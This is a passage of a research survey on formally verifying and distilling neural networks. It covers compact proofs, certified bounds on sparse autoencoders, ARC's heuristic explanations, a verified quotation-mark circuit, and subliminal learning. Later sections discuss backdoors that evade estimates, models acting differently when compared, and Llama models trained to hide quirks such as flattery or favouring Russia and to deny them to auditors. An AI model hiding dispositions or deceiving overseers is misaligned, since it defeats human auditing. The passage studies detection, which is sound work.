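The networks that find the largest number have no MLP, which is usually the hardest part of a transformer to explain. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to one-layer transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. For example, 50 + 20 = 70, so the answer is 11.

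These networks represent numbers as angles, like positions on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how its 512 ReLUs turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, with each ReLU supplying one rectangle. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and a possible answer $c$, the area is

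$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $k$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. The network combines the results for several values of $k$, which separates the correct answer from the others.

The proof bounds the error using the fact that the curve's slope is never more than 2. If a rectangle matches the curve at one point, then at a distance $x$ from that point the two differ by at most $2x$. Adding up these limits for all the rectangles bounds the total error without running the network on any inputs. For the main network, the resulting bound was 48% to 70% of the average area, depending on $k$, while the measured error was only 3% to 5%. Most of the errors cancel because some rectangles are too high and others too low,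 but the proof adds up the limits as if none of them did.

The explanation doesn't fit every network equally well. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every ReLU used the same main frequency for its input and output, as the explanation requires. There are only 3,481 pairs of inputs, so running the network on all of them would be easy and would give a better answer. The proof shows that an explanation of an MLP can replace some of this work, but it covers only the MLP's approximation and doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

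Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) also used compact proofs in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They studied a kind of network whose published explanations have repeatedly turned out to be incomplete.

### Certified limits for parts of a language model

More recent work has used general network verifiers to connect an interpretation to a larger model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied transcoders and sparse autoencoders, the feature-based replacements that researchers use to read a language model's internal activations. In their example, the most active features for a sentence concern culturing a pathogen. Replacing a word with a synonym changes them to features about workplace culture, so anyone relying on the features to spot dangerous requests would miss the reworded request.

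Ladner and Althoff wanted to limit how far the replacement's output could differ from that of the part of GPT-2 it replaces, for all such rewordings. For each layer, they defined a continuous region containing the activations for the reworded sentences. They then used a verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs over this region, much as Xiang and Shao did for compressed aircraft controllers. They also searched the region for inputs that make the difference large. The true maximum over the region lies between the largest difference they found and the bound they proved.

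Ladner and Althoff proved that, for a typical test sentence, no number in the layer 1 sparse autoencoder's reconstruction was off by more than 1. The proved limit was larger in later layers, and the search found inputs with large differences there too, so crude bounds can't fully explain the increase. They argue that the replacements for later layers may be too unfaithful to interpret. When they retrained the layer 6 autoencoder to make verification easier, the proved limit fell by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that the feature would stay in the top 20 after rewording. GPT-2's own instability may be part of the reason, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases.

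These guarantees cover one layer at a time. Verifiers can't yet carry the set of reworded sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region separately. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits with provable guarantees over continuous ranges of inputs. It also depends on verifiers, and notes that they remain limited for the most advanced models.

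### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on finding the largest number but doubted that proofs could cover large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof must allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, even when those interactions are irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Ruling them out means proving that there is no hidden structure, which is often extremely hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians generally expect it.

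ARC proposed using "heuristic explanations" instead. These give a best guess, assuming there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For example, if we know of no pattern in the digits of π, our best guess is that one in ten is a zero, and we revise that guess if someone finds a pattern. For the 32 small errors above, a heuristic explanation would estimate a total of about 0.6 instead of assuming 3.2. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest number, and the explanation's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

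People can invent a heuristic explanation for almost anything, so ARC needed a way to judge such explanations. Its method, surprise accounting, measures how surprising a fact remains given the explanation, then adds the surprise of the explanation itself. The best explanation has the lowest total. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise and a one-in-eight event has 3.

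ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit has two halves, which use the same inputs and meet at a final gate. It looks random, but the output is true for all 256 combinations of inputs. ARC compares four explanations:

1. With no explanation, each output has an even chance of being true, so the surprise is 256 bits.
2. The final gate is an OR, which gives true three times out of four on random inputs. It costs 1 bit to say that the gate is an OR and not an AND. The remaining surprise is $256 \times \log_2(4/3)$, or about 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25.
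3. The NOT gates in one half follow a pattern set by the other half. Describing this costs another 15 bits and makes a true output slightly more likely, about 78%. The total barely changes, at 107.17 bits.
4. Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. This costs 7 more bits, for a total of 23, and leaves no surprise at all. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, it means that one half always gives the opposite answer to the other, so at least one of them is always true.

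The third explanation by itself is hardly better than the second, but it makes the fourth possible. A lookup table of all the answers is also a legitimate explanation, but it is so large that it is the best one only if the network has no simpler structure. This gives a numerical way to decide when to stop looking for a simpler description, which was a problem in earlier attempts at distillation.

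The fourth explanation is also a proof, but the second and third are not. Those two don't rule out the circuit outputting false on some input, and a heuristic explanation of a large network normally wouldn't either. Its estimate can be badly wrong if the network has structure that nobody has noticed. If training had given all 32 errors the same sign, the total would be 3.2, and the estimate of 0.6 would be far too low. This matters most when someone has deliberately hidden a harmful behaviour in the network, because that behaviour depends on the kind of coincidence that the method assumes is absent. ARC expected to have to build explanations alongside training, partly to account for such backdoors.

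A heuristic explanation therefore doesn't guarantee the second link. But it may give a useful estimate for a network where the best available proof guarantees nothing, perhaps even for failures too rare to find by sampling. When ARC published the proposal, it was still designing algorithms to find such explanations in real networks.

### Smaller networks that always err on the safe side

Another way to keep the certainty is to build the distillate so that its output is never lower than the original's. If the specification sets an upper limit and the distillate never exceeds it, neither does the original. This holds even if the two models disagree on every input, so there is no need to measure agreement. Yizhak Elboher, Justin Gottschlich and Guy Katz described such a method for ReLU networks in 2020.

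The method merges units. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

$$y = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

To merge the two ReLUs, we take the larger of the two weights on each input, 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. Since the inputs are never negative, the merged unit is at least as large as either original. We then count it twice, because it replaces two units:

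$$\hat{y} = 2\,\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2).$$

So $\hat{y}$ is at least $y$ for every input. The largest possible value of $\hat{y}$ is 4, which proves that $y$ never exceeds 4.

Suppose the specification sets a limit of 3.5. The merged network breaks it at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, where $\hat{y}$ is 4, but the original gives only 3 there. The merged network was too crude, so the method splits some merged units and tries again. If the original had also broken the limit at that input, the violation would be real. In the worst case, the method returns to the original network.

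In larger networks, increasing a unit may raise the output through one connection and lower it through another. The method therefore splits such units into copies that each push the output in only one direction. It then takes the larger weights for units that raise the output and the smaller weights for those that lower it.

This guarantees the second link by construction, which is impossible with a trained distillate. But the smaller network is no easier for a person to understand, and every merger loosens the bound. Merging too many units gives a bound that is valid but too weak to be useful, as with the shortest compact proofs.

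### Testing an explanation one component at a time

In 2024, Nils Palumbo and colleagues proposed axioms that a mechanistic explanation should satisfy. They borrowed the idea from program analysis, where engineers replace a program's exact values with simpler descriptions, such as "positive" or "negative", and check that each step still makes sense.

An explanation in this framework describes each component as a simple step. It also needs a way to translate the network's activations into the terms of that step, and a way to translate them back. The axioms then require four things, each for most inputs:

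- The described step gives the same result as the real component, once translated.
- The whole chain of described steps up to that point also gives the same result as the network.
- Replacing one component with its described step leaves the network's final answer unchanged.
- Replacing everything up to that point with the described steps does too.

The last two requirements test whether the explanation captures everything that later components use. An explanation could correctly describe one feature of a component's output but leave out another that affects the answer.

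Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a transformer trained to solve 2-SAT. Each 2-SAT problem is a list of two-part conditions, such as "A or B" and "not A or B", and the network has to determine whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. In this example, making B true satisfies both conditions. According to their explanation, the first layer breaks the problem into its separate conditions, and the second tries different choices of true and false.

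If a description has four steps and each one differs from its component on at most 1% of inputs, the whole description matches the network on at least 96% of inputs, because the failure rates add up to at most 4%. Small numerical errors don't build up from one step to the next in this calculation, because each step works with symbols such as "true", and an error that doesn't change the symbol has no effect on the next step. However, Palumbo and colleagues measured these rates on samples of inputs, so the rates are evidence about typical inputs and not a guarantee for all of them. A guarantee would require a proof that each step matches its component on every input in the declared domain.

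## A verified circuit in a GPT-2-sized model: closing quotation marks

In the July 2026 preprint *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, independent researcher Neel Somani tried to prove exact facts about a circuit in a GPT-2-sized language model for every prompt on a declared list. He drafted the preprint with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. He released the code and a record of the checks for each prompt so that others can repeat them, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication yet.

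The main task is to close a quotation with the right mark. After `She said "hello`, the model should choose a double mark, and after `She said 'hello`, a single one. In a companion task, the model chooses between a square and a curly closing bracket. For both tasks, it needs only to find the opening symbol and copy its type.

Somani compares only the scores of the two candidate marks. If a model gives the double mark a score of 3, the single mark 1 and the word "and" 5, it will write "and", but Somani counts the double mark as its choice. His proofs therefore don't cover whether the model closes the quotation.

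### The four properties

A short reference program defines the right answer for each prompt. Somani then checks four properties of a circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit chooses the same mark as the reference program on every prompt.
- Invariance: irrelevant changes to the prompt don't change the choice.
- Necessity: for each connection in the circuit, there is at least one prompt on which deleting that connection changes the choice.
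- Robustness: small changes to the numbers inside the circuit, just before it computes its final scores, don't change the choice.

Equivalence matters most, because a circuit that always chose the double mark would be perfectly invariant and could be very robust, but it would be wrong whenever the correct mark was single. Ladner and Althoff similarly point out that if a feature-based replacement always showed the same safe features, no rewording could change them, but they would reveal nothing about the model. Invariance also follows from equivalence whenever the reference program ignores the irrelevant change, because the circuit then ignores it too.

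Robustness is the only property that covers infinitely many cases. The last step of the network multiplies a list of internal numbers by a set of weights for each mark and adds up the results. Let $m$ be the chosen mark's lead over the other, and let $w_i$ be the difference between the two marks' weights for the $i$-th number. If no number changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the lead can shrink by at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The choice is therefore safe as long as

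$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Suppose three internal numbers have weight differences of 0.5, −1 and 1.5, and the lead is 0.06. The absolute values of the differences add up to 3, so the radius is 0.06/3 = 0.02. If every internal number moves by 0.01 in the worst direction, the lead falls to 0.03 and the choice stays the same.

This formula works only if nothing comes between the internal numbers and the final weights. Most transformers have a normalisation step there, which made verification harder even in a tiny network. Somani first trained a transformer with about 8,000 weights on both tasks, each with 128 possible inputs. He used a form of normalisation built from straight-line pieces, which a solver can handle, and proved all four properties for a quote circuit with three connections and a bracket circuit with six. But when he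 retrained the same design, the verifier could neither prove nor disprove robustness for half of the inputs, because small changes could cross the boundary between pieces. It found no change that altered the choice. A version without normalisation had no such boundaries, and the proof succeeded.

### Circuits that missed one prompt

At GPT-2 scale, Somani first tried to extract circuits from the trained model. He fixed the procedure in advance and set some prompts aside until he had chosen a circuit. He never reused a set of prompts as a fresh test after seeing the results on it.

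The extracted circuits were exact on the data used to find them. On fresh prompts, they got 247 of 256, 255 of 256 and 511 of 512 right. After several bracket circuits had failed on a single prompt, he began to prefer the circuit with the largest lead on its weakest prompt, rather than the smallest circuit. In the last round, the quote circuit still missed one prompt.

These scores are all well above the 90% match that Huang and colleagues required before calling a RASP program faithful. But a single exception makes a claim about every prompt false, and if the best score is typical, there would be about 2,000 errors in a million uses. Someone who had checked the circuit only on the extraction data would have seen no errors.

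Somani found an exact bracket circuit, but it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly simplified the model. A behaviour that takes one line to describe can apparently depend on small contributions from the whole network. The quote circuit he eventually verified has only three connections, but that doesn't show that the network handles quotation marks more simply than brackets, because he built the quote circuit himself and extracted the bracket circuit from the trained network.

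### Making the network easier to verify

Somani concluded that he would have to build a circuit he could verify. He trained his own GPT-2-sized models on web text instead of starting from OpenAI's GPT-2 weights, and he changed three parts of the design.

He replaced softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, with sparsemax. Softmax gives every position some weight, but sparsemax can give a position a weight of exactly zero. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 57%, 35% and 8%, while sparsemax gives 75%, 25% and 0%. He also replaced the curved activation function in the MLPs with LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant.

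Finally, Somani removed layer normalisation, because computing a standard deviation for each input requires square roots and division. Over 5,000 extra training steps, he gradually replaced the standard deviation with a fixed constant at each of the 25 places where it occurs. He could then merge the constants into the neighbouring weights. Because he trained the model until it worked with the constants, he did not have to assume, as Huang and colleagues did, that a constant would work as well as normalisation.

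Removing normalisation raised the model's perplexity on web text from about 24.5 to 24.7 (0.9%). All three changes together raised it about 7% above the 23.0 of an ordinary model that Somani trained himself. On text from Wikipedia, the final model had a slightly better perplexity than the ordinary one, at 52.5 against 53.0. He warns that this result comes from a single run and may partly reflect the extra training. These differences come from preparing the network, before he put any program into it.

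Simplifying the tiny network made the verification problem much smaller. Describing the quote circuit to the solver took about 113,000 logical statements per connection with straight-line normalisation, 66,000 without normalisation, and 31,000 once a program replaced attention.

### A program that the network ignored

The query-key products in an ordinary attention head are hard for a solver to handle because both factors are unknown. Somani replaced them with a short program that uses only the tokens and their positions to select where the head attends. As in the attention programs that Hayes and colleagues studied, learned weights still determine what information the head reads and writes.

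Putting in a program disturbs the rest of the network, so Somani retrained the tiny model to make it work again. This restored the right answers, and in one run it left almost no gap in output probabilities. But he could then switch the program off without changing the model's choice, because the network had learned another way to do the task during retraining.

He next penalised the network for getting the right answer when he switched off any of the replaced heads. This made the network rely on those heads, but part of the computation moved to a later head. To stop this, he had to apply the penalty to the heads both separately and together, in the full network and in the circuit alone, and then also replace the later head with a program.

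For the GPT-2-sized model, he used a simpler and stricter method, constrained calibration. He froze every weight outside the program heads and recorded a hash of them, a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. He then trained only the weights that the program heads use to read and write information. If $N_0$ is the network just after he installs the program, $N_1$ is the network after calibration, and "off" means that the program heads contribute nothing, then

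$$N_1^{\text{off}}(x) = N_0^{\text{off}}(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

This is true because the trained weights act only on information that passes through the program heads. With those heads switched off, the trained weights have no effect, so the two networks are identical. Calibration therefore can't create a route around the program or remove an existing one.

### The result on 1,280 prompts

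The finished circuit has three connections: from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from the first MLP to the program head, and from the program head to the final scores. The verifier evaluates the circuit on each of the 1,280 prompts using exact fractions.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | Holds for all 1,280 prompts |
| Invariance | Holds for all 1,280 prompts |
| Necessity | Deleting any of the three connections changes the choice on 640 prompts |
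| Robustness | Holds for changes of up to 0.01; the smallest certified radius is 0.01515 |

The necessity result makes sense because the circuit is a chain. Cutting it anywhere stops information about the opening mark from reaching the end, so the cut circuit probably gives the same answer every time and gets about half of the prompts wrong.

The standard deviation near the end of the full network was about 0.3, so the radius of 0.01 is around 3% of the typical variation. The many components that the circuit leaves out probably contribute far more than that, so the robustness result can't extend the proof from the circuit to the whole network.

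Somani used the same 1,280 prompts to choose the program, calibrate it and verify the circuit, and he makes no claim about any others. The extracted circuits were in much the same position before their tests on new data, since they were also exact on the data used to find them. The proof removes any doubt about those 1,280 prompts, but a test on new ones would show more about how the circuit behaves in general.

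### Two routes to the same answer

Somani also checked whether the full network needs the program heads. When he switched them off, the frozen network still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right, or 98%. Because of the identity above, this figure is the same before and after calibration. The program therefore corrected at most 24 answers.

Inside the circuit, by contrast, cutting off the program head changes the answer on 640 prompts. Both results are correct because the circuit has only one route from the opening mark to the answer, while the full network has at least two. The proof covers only the route Somani installed.

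Agreement in outputs doesn't establish agreement in mechanism here. On nearly all of these prompts, the network gives the right mark with or without the program, so we can't tell from its outputs which route produced them. If the two routes disagreed on an unusual prompt, the full network's answer would depend on which route contributed more to the scores, and the proof doesn't establish which one would.

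The closest thing to outside scrutiny is *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which tested a related method, the circuits that Gao and colleagues extract from weight-sparse transformers. Most of its experiments set everything outside the circuit to zero, just as Somani deletes a connection by setting it to zero.

In one experiment, researchers searched a trained model for a circuit that would do a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. They found one with about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 units. Deleting enough parts of a large network can apparently produce a behaviour that the network was never using.

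Another experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two people in the search sentences were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by using the first name, or by using the second name and giving the opposite answer. The researcher ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well. Many of them failed completely on sentences with two people of the same sex, which the full model got right 81% of the time. Those circuits matched the model's answers on the declared domain by a method the model wasn't relying on.

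How researchers extract and compare circuits can also change the conclusion. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. The lists of the ten most important heads in an ordinary model and a sparse one overlapped a lot. Much of the overlap came from a fixed rule for breaking ties, and it fell sharply when they broke ties at random. They conclude that preserving a behaviour doesn't single out one circuit.

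### A modified model and the original

Somani says explicitly that he didn't verify the original model. His proof is about a circuit inside a network with different attention and activations, no normalisation, an installed program and newly calibrated weights. A conclusion about the original model would also require the second link, a proof that the circuit and the original choose the same quotation mark throughout the declared domain.

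Ladner and Althoff worked on that link directly for an unmodified GPT-2, but many of their bounds are too large to be useful. Somani got exact results by changing the network until it was easy to verify. Gross and colleagues' compact proofs also cover unmodified weights, but for a far smaller transformer. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that such proof-based methods still run only on small models, and that they certify behaviour without identifying a unique true circuit.

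A proof about a modified model is enough if people then use that model, as in the plan to run only verified code. Here, they would have to run the three-connection circuit alone, which can only choose between two quotation marks. If they ran the full modified network, the unverified route would also be active.

Somani suggests that constrained calibration might also work on an ordinary pretrained model, because the proof doesn't have to describe the frozen part. That would avoid most of the design changes and their drawbacks. He hasn't tested this, and the model would still have a new part.

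### A program refuted by a counterexample

Somani also tried a method that leaves the circuit unchanged. It comes from his earlier project *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), which he posted on the forum Hacker News in January to ask for feedback. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small ReLU network, called a surrogate, to give the same answers as the circuit on a limited set of short inputs.
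2. Search for a short program that reproduces the circuit's answers, using templates such as counters and on-off switches.
3. Ask a solver for an input on which the program and the surrogate disagree.

The solver compares the program with the surrogate because it can't easily handle the circuit itself. If the surrogate matches the circuit on every input in the set, and the solver proves that the program and the surrogate never disagree on that set, then the program matches the circuit on the whole set. If the surrogate is checked against the circuit only on a sample, the conclusion is weaker.

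For a bracket-counting circuit, the solver proved that a compact program was equivalent. For a quote-tracking circuit, the search found a program that matched every example used to fit it, but the solver then found a three-token input that produced a disagreement. Given an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark, the program chose the double quotation mark, while both the circuit and the surrogate chose the single one.

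The program's answer is correct, since the open quotation began with a double mark, but it differs from the circuit's. Someone who trusted the perfect score and checked only the program would have concluded that the circuit handles this input correctly. The input is artificial, and the error may never matter in real text, but checking only the program could also miss an error that does.

No other program that the templates allow was equivalent to the circuit either. A more complicated program might be, and the counterexample could help someone find it. Somani proposes using each failure to suggest a new condition or variable for the next search.

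### Could one simply run all the prompts?

One objection is that a proof is unnecessary for only 1,280 prompts, since one can run the circuit on each prompt and compare its answer with the reference program's.

Somani accepts that running all 128 inputs is enough to establish equivalence in the tiny network, and that the formal proof mainly checks that he described the circuit to the solver correctly. He replies that a solver can also check other kinds of claim written in the same language. It can look for an input on which a connection matters, return a counterexample when an explanation is wrong, and cover a continuous range of internal changes, which no list of tests can do.

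This is only partly convincing for the GPT-2-sized circuit. Checking invariance only requires comparing answers we already have. Checking necessity takes another 3,840 runs, one for each pairing of a prompt with a deleted connection. Robustness covers infinitely many changes, but the formula above checks it with one division per prompt. The solver has nothing to search for, and Somani reports that its final comparisons took no measurable time.

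The full check took 67 seconds. Preparation took 16 seconds and the prompts took the rest, at about 0.04 seconds each, so a million prompts would take about 11 hours. As with ordinary testing, the running time grows with the number of prompts. The method adds exact arithmetic, which rules out rounding errors in the check but not in the program that people run.

A proof would be much more valuable if it covered too many prompts to list, and the circuit's design might allow this. The first MLP processes each position separately, and its only input in this circuit is the embeddings. If the program always selects only the opening mark, the circuit's output can depend only on that mark and its position. With two kinds of opening mark and 1,024 possible positions, 2,048 calculations would cover every prompt that fits in the model's context. One would still have to prove that the program always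 finds the opening mark, including in text with apostrophes, which look like single quotation marks. Somani makes no such claim, and the proof would still not cover the rest of the network.

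## Looking for rare behaviour by comparing a network with its distillate

Several of Somani's extracted circuits were right on every prompt used to find them but failed on a single new one. His tests had only a few hundred prompts, so they were unlikely to reveal much rarer failures. Such failures can still matter in a widely used network. For example, a network that handles ten million requests a day and does something harmful on one in a million will do it about ten times a day.

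Suppose a network and its distillate disagree on a fraction $p$ of inputs. The chance that $n$ random inputs show no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. This chance falls to 5% when $pn = \ln 20$, or about 3. So if a test on $n$ inputs finds no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that

$$p \le \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 10,000 inputs, the limit is 300 disagreements per million, which is 300 times the rate of a one-in-a-million failure. The 10,000 inputs have only about a 1% chance of including such a failure. The limit is also the error term when someone transfers a proof from the distillate to the network, so a small test makes that guarantee weak too.

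Like any measured disagreement rate, the limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. The models could agree on every test input in English and still disagree on every request in Welsh. The test inputs also have to be fresh, because a perfect score doesn't support the limit if engineers have retrained the distillate to fix its disagreements on those same inputs. A network might also behave differently when people are comparing it with its distillate.

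### Disagreement as an alarm

Comparing the two models while the network is in use removes the need to find the rare input in advance. In a forum discussion of anomaly detection, someone suggested running the network and its distillate side by side. If their outputs are close enough, the user gets the network's answer. Otherwise the system flags the input and withholds the answer.

The person who suggested this doubted that it was worth doing. Anyone with a good distillate could use it alone, which takes less compute than running both models and always gives an answer. The alarm is worth running mainly when the network's answers are better than the distillate's, but then the network will be right in many of the disagreements.

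The bigger difficulty is that harmful inputs are rare. Let $h$ be the share of inputs that are harmful, meaning that the network does something harmful on them. Let $c$ be the share of those on which the models disagree, and $q$ the share of ordinary inputs on which they disagree. The share of flags that are real is then

$$\frac{hc}{hc + (1-h)q}.$$

Suppose one input in 100,000 is harmful, the alarm catches all of them, and the models disagree on 5% of ordinary inputs. A million inputs then produce 10 real flags and about 50,000 false ones, so only one flag in 5,000 is real. If each flag takes a minute to review, reviewers spend about 83 hours for every harmful input they find. A 5% disagreement rate is not unusually high, since the RASP programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from small transformers disagreed with those transformers on about 5% of inputs.

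A distillate that matches the network more closely produces fewer false flags, but it may also reproduce the network's fault. If both models do the same harmful thing, comparing them won't flag it. The second and third rows show what could happen if a closer match also meant copying more of the fault.

| Disagreement on ordinary inputs | Harmful inputs caught | False flags per million | Real flags per million | Share of flags that are real |
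|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 50,000 | 10 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1% | Half | 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.001% | One in ten | 10 | 1 | 1 in 11 |

The last alarm is easy to review but misses nine out of ten harmful inputs. The alarm works well only if the distillate copies nearly everything except the fault.

A distillate may not learn a network's fault if the fault is rare. If the fault appears on one input in 100,000, a set of 20,000 training examples has only an 18% chance of including it. But a distillate can learn about inputs it never trained on. Hinton and colleagues found that theirs recognised most handwritten 3s without having seen one. A very small distillate might not learn the fault, but it would also get wrong some unusual inputs that the network handles correctly, and the comparison would flag those too.

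Someone replied in the forum that the alarm should flag an output only if the network produced it for a different reason than usual, so larger harmless differences would not set it off. A researcher at ARC, which has worked on this idea, wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet stated it as a precise mathematical conjecture.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a language model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and train a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may say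 "cat" much more often than it did before training.

The original explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Take a network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, both 0 at first. Its numerical output is $u + v$, and its liking for cats is $v$. Someone creates the teacher by raising $v$ to 1, which also raises the numerical output to 1. A student that starts from the original weights then trains only on the teacher's numerical output. Both weights affect this output equally, so training raises both to 0.5. The student has acquired half of the teacher's liking for cats from data that contain only numbers. If the liking for cats depended instead on a third weight that didn't affect the numerical output, the student would acquire none of it.

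Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this result, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the proof assumes a single step of training, while real students take many. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the student learns to shift its activations in a direction similar to the teacher's. It is still unclear why some traits transfer and others don't.

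Later experiments have given conflicting results about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small addition to the weights. Whether a preference transferred depended on the size of this addition, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them, compared with a baseline of 9%.

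Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that preferences passed from teacher to student when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found this transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though it was usually much weaker when the student learned from numbers. When teacher and student began as copies of the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, with a median increase of less than one point.

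When the student instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, copies of the same model had no consistent advantage, so choosing an unrelated student isn't a reliable way to keep a trait out of a distillate.

Most of this evidence concerns preferences for animals. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method, in which a prompt gives the teacher its trait, failed to transfer a more complex idea, "AI is superior to humans". Even simple preferences transferred meaningfully in only one of the four models tested. The evidence shows that a distillate can inherit a trait that nobody could find by reading the training data, but not how often it would inherit a dangerous one.

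### Auditing a student of a suspect model

If the distillate inherits a fault from the original network, comparing the two won't reveal it, but the distillate might still help an auditor. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed training a student on the outputs of a suspect language model and then questioning the student, which may be worse at hiding what it has inherited.

Redwood Research discussed an early version of this idea in 2025 in *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, which is mainly about removing harmful dispositions while keeping abilities. Developers have little choice about what data they need to make a model capable, but once they have such a model, they can choose which of its outputs to use for distillation and filter out the bad ones.

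The post also suggests that developers could detect subtle sabotage in those outputs by questioning the student throughout training. At first, the student is honest but too weak to recognise the sabotage, and by the end it may understand the sabotage but lie about it. In between, there may be a period when it understands the sabotage and would still answer honestly.

Redwood Research calls distillation techniques only "mildly to moderately promising". Filters may miss subtle bad examples, and even harmless outputs may contain enough information for the student to develop the same internal structure as the original. If training capable models tends to produce harmful dispositions anyway, distilling them may not help. The student's answers might not convince sceptics, because interpreting them would require complicated experiments.

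Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tested a version of the proposal in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They argue that training a student on ordinary chat answers might transfer a disposition subliminally while teaching the student little about how to pass an audit. Hiding a disposition may also take abilities that a weaker student lacks. If the disposition doesn't transfer, the developers may get a more capable model they can trust. The plan fails if the student inherits both the disposition and enough ability to hide it.

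The teachers were 14 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Other researchers had given each one a secret quirk, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and had then trained it not to admit it. Prasanna and colleagues collected each teacher's answers to ordinary requests and used them to train a student, a copy of the Llama model that had never had the quirk. They then asked the teachers and students questions such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?"

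With generic instructions, the teachers admitted their quirks in 4% of answers and the students in 16%. These rates rose to 7% and 40% with instructions that encouraged honesty, and to 22% and 65% with the strongest encouragement to disclose. The student figures are the highest reached during training, but Prasanna and colleagues found that the results didn't depend on using the peak figures. Students of a teacher with no quirk rarely made false confessions, except for two quirks that resemble what the model tends to invent when pressed to name a goal.

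The extra confessions also helped an auditor that didn't know what to look for. The auditor, another language model, saw three random answers and identified at least the topic of the quirk 78% of the time for students and 38% for teachers.

For some quirks, confessions rose and then fell during training. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that these students learned the quirk first and learned to hide it later. This would create a period when a student has the quirk but does not yet hide it, as hoped for in the 2025 post. The rise and fall largely disappeared when the researchers used teachers that had not been trained to hide their quirks.

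The students seem to have learned most of this subliminally. One quirk was to become peppier as a conversation went on, but the training data contained only single replies, which can't show such a change. Under the strongest encouragement, the students still described the quirk in over 80% of answers. Removing every example that visibly showed a quirk made no significant difference to confessions. This matters for rare behaviour, because an auditor may never see an example of it in the suspect model's outputs.

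Students from a smaller Llama model confessed in only 18% of answers under the strongest encouragement, slightly less than the teachers. Prasanna and colleagues therefore now recommend using a version of the suspect model from before its reinforcement learning as the student. They acknowledge that this weakens the proposal, since that version may already be able to hide things from auditors.

The method also did poorly with teachers trained to hide their quirks with a different technique. Those teachers admitted to the quirk in 0.3% of answers, and their students in 7%. The teachers may have passed on a stronger tendency to hide the quirk, or they may have lost awareness of it. Prasanna and colleagues favour the second explanation but aren't sure.

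The experiments haven't tested the main claim, that a harmful disposition transfers more readily than the ability to evade an audit. The teachers had been trained to deny their quirks, which required no special skill. Nobody yet has a test model that reliably evades audits through skill.

Auditors can therefore check the original for any trait the student reports, but the original may also have traits the student doesn't report. Tang and colleagues found that models differ in how readily they pass on and acquire preferences, so a trait that one student fails to inherit might appear in another.

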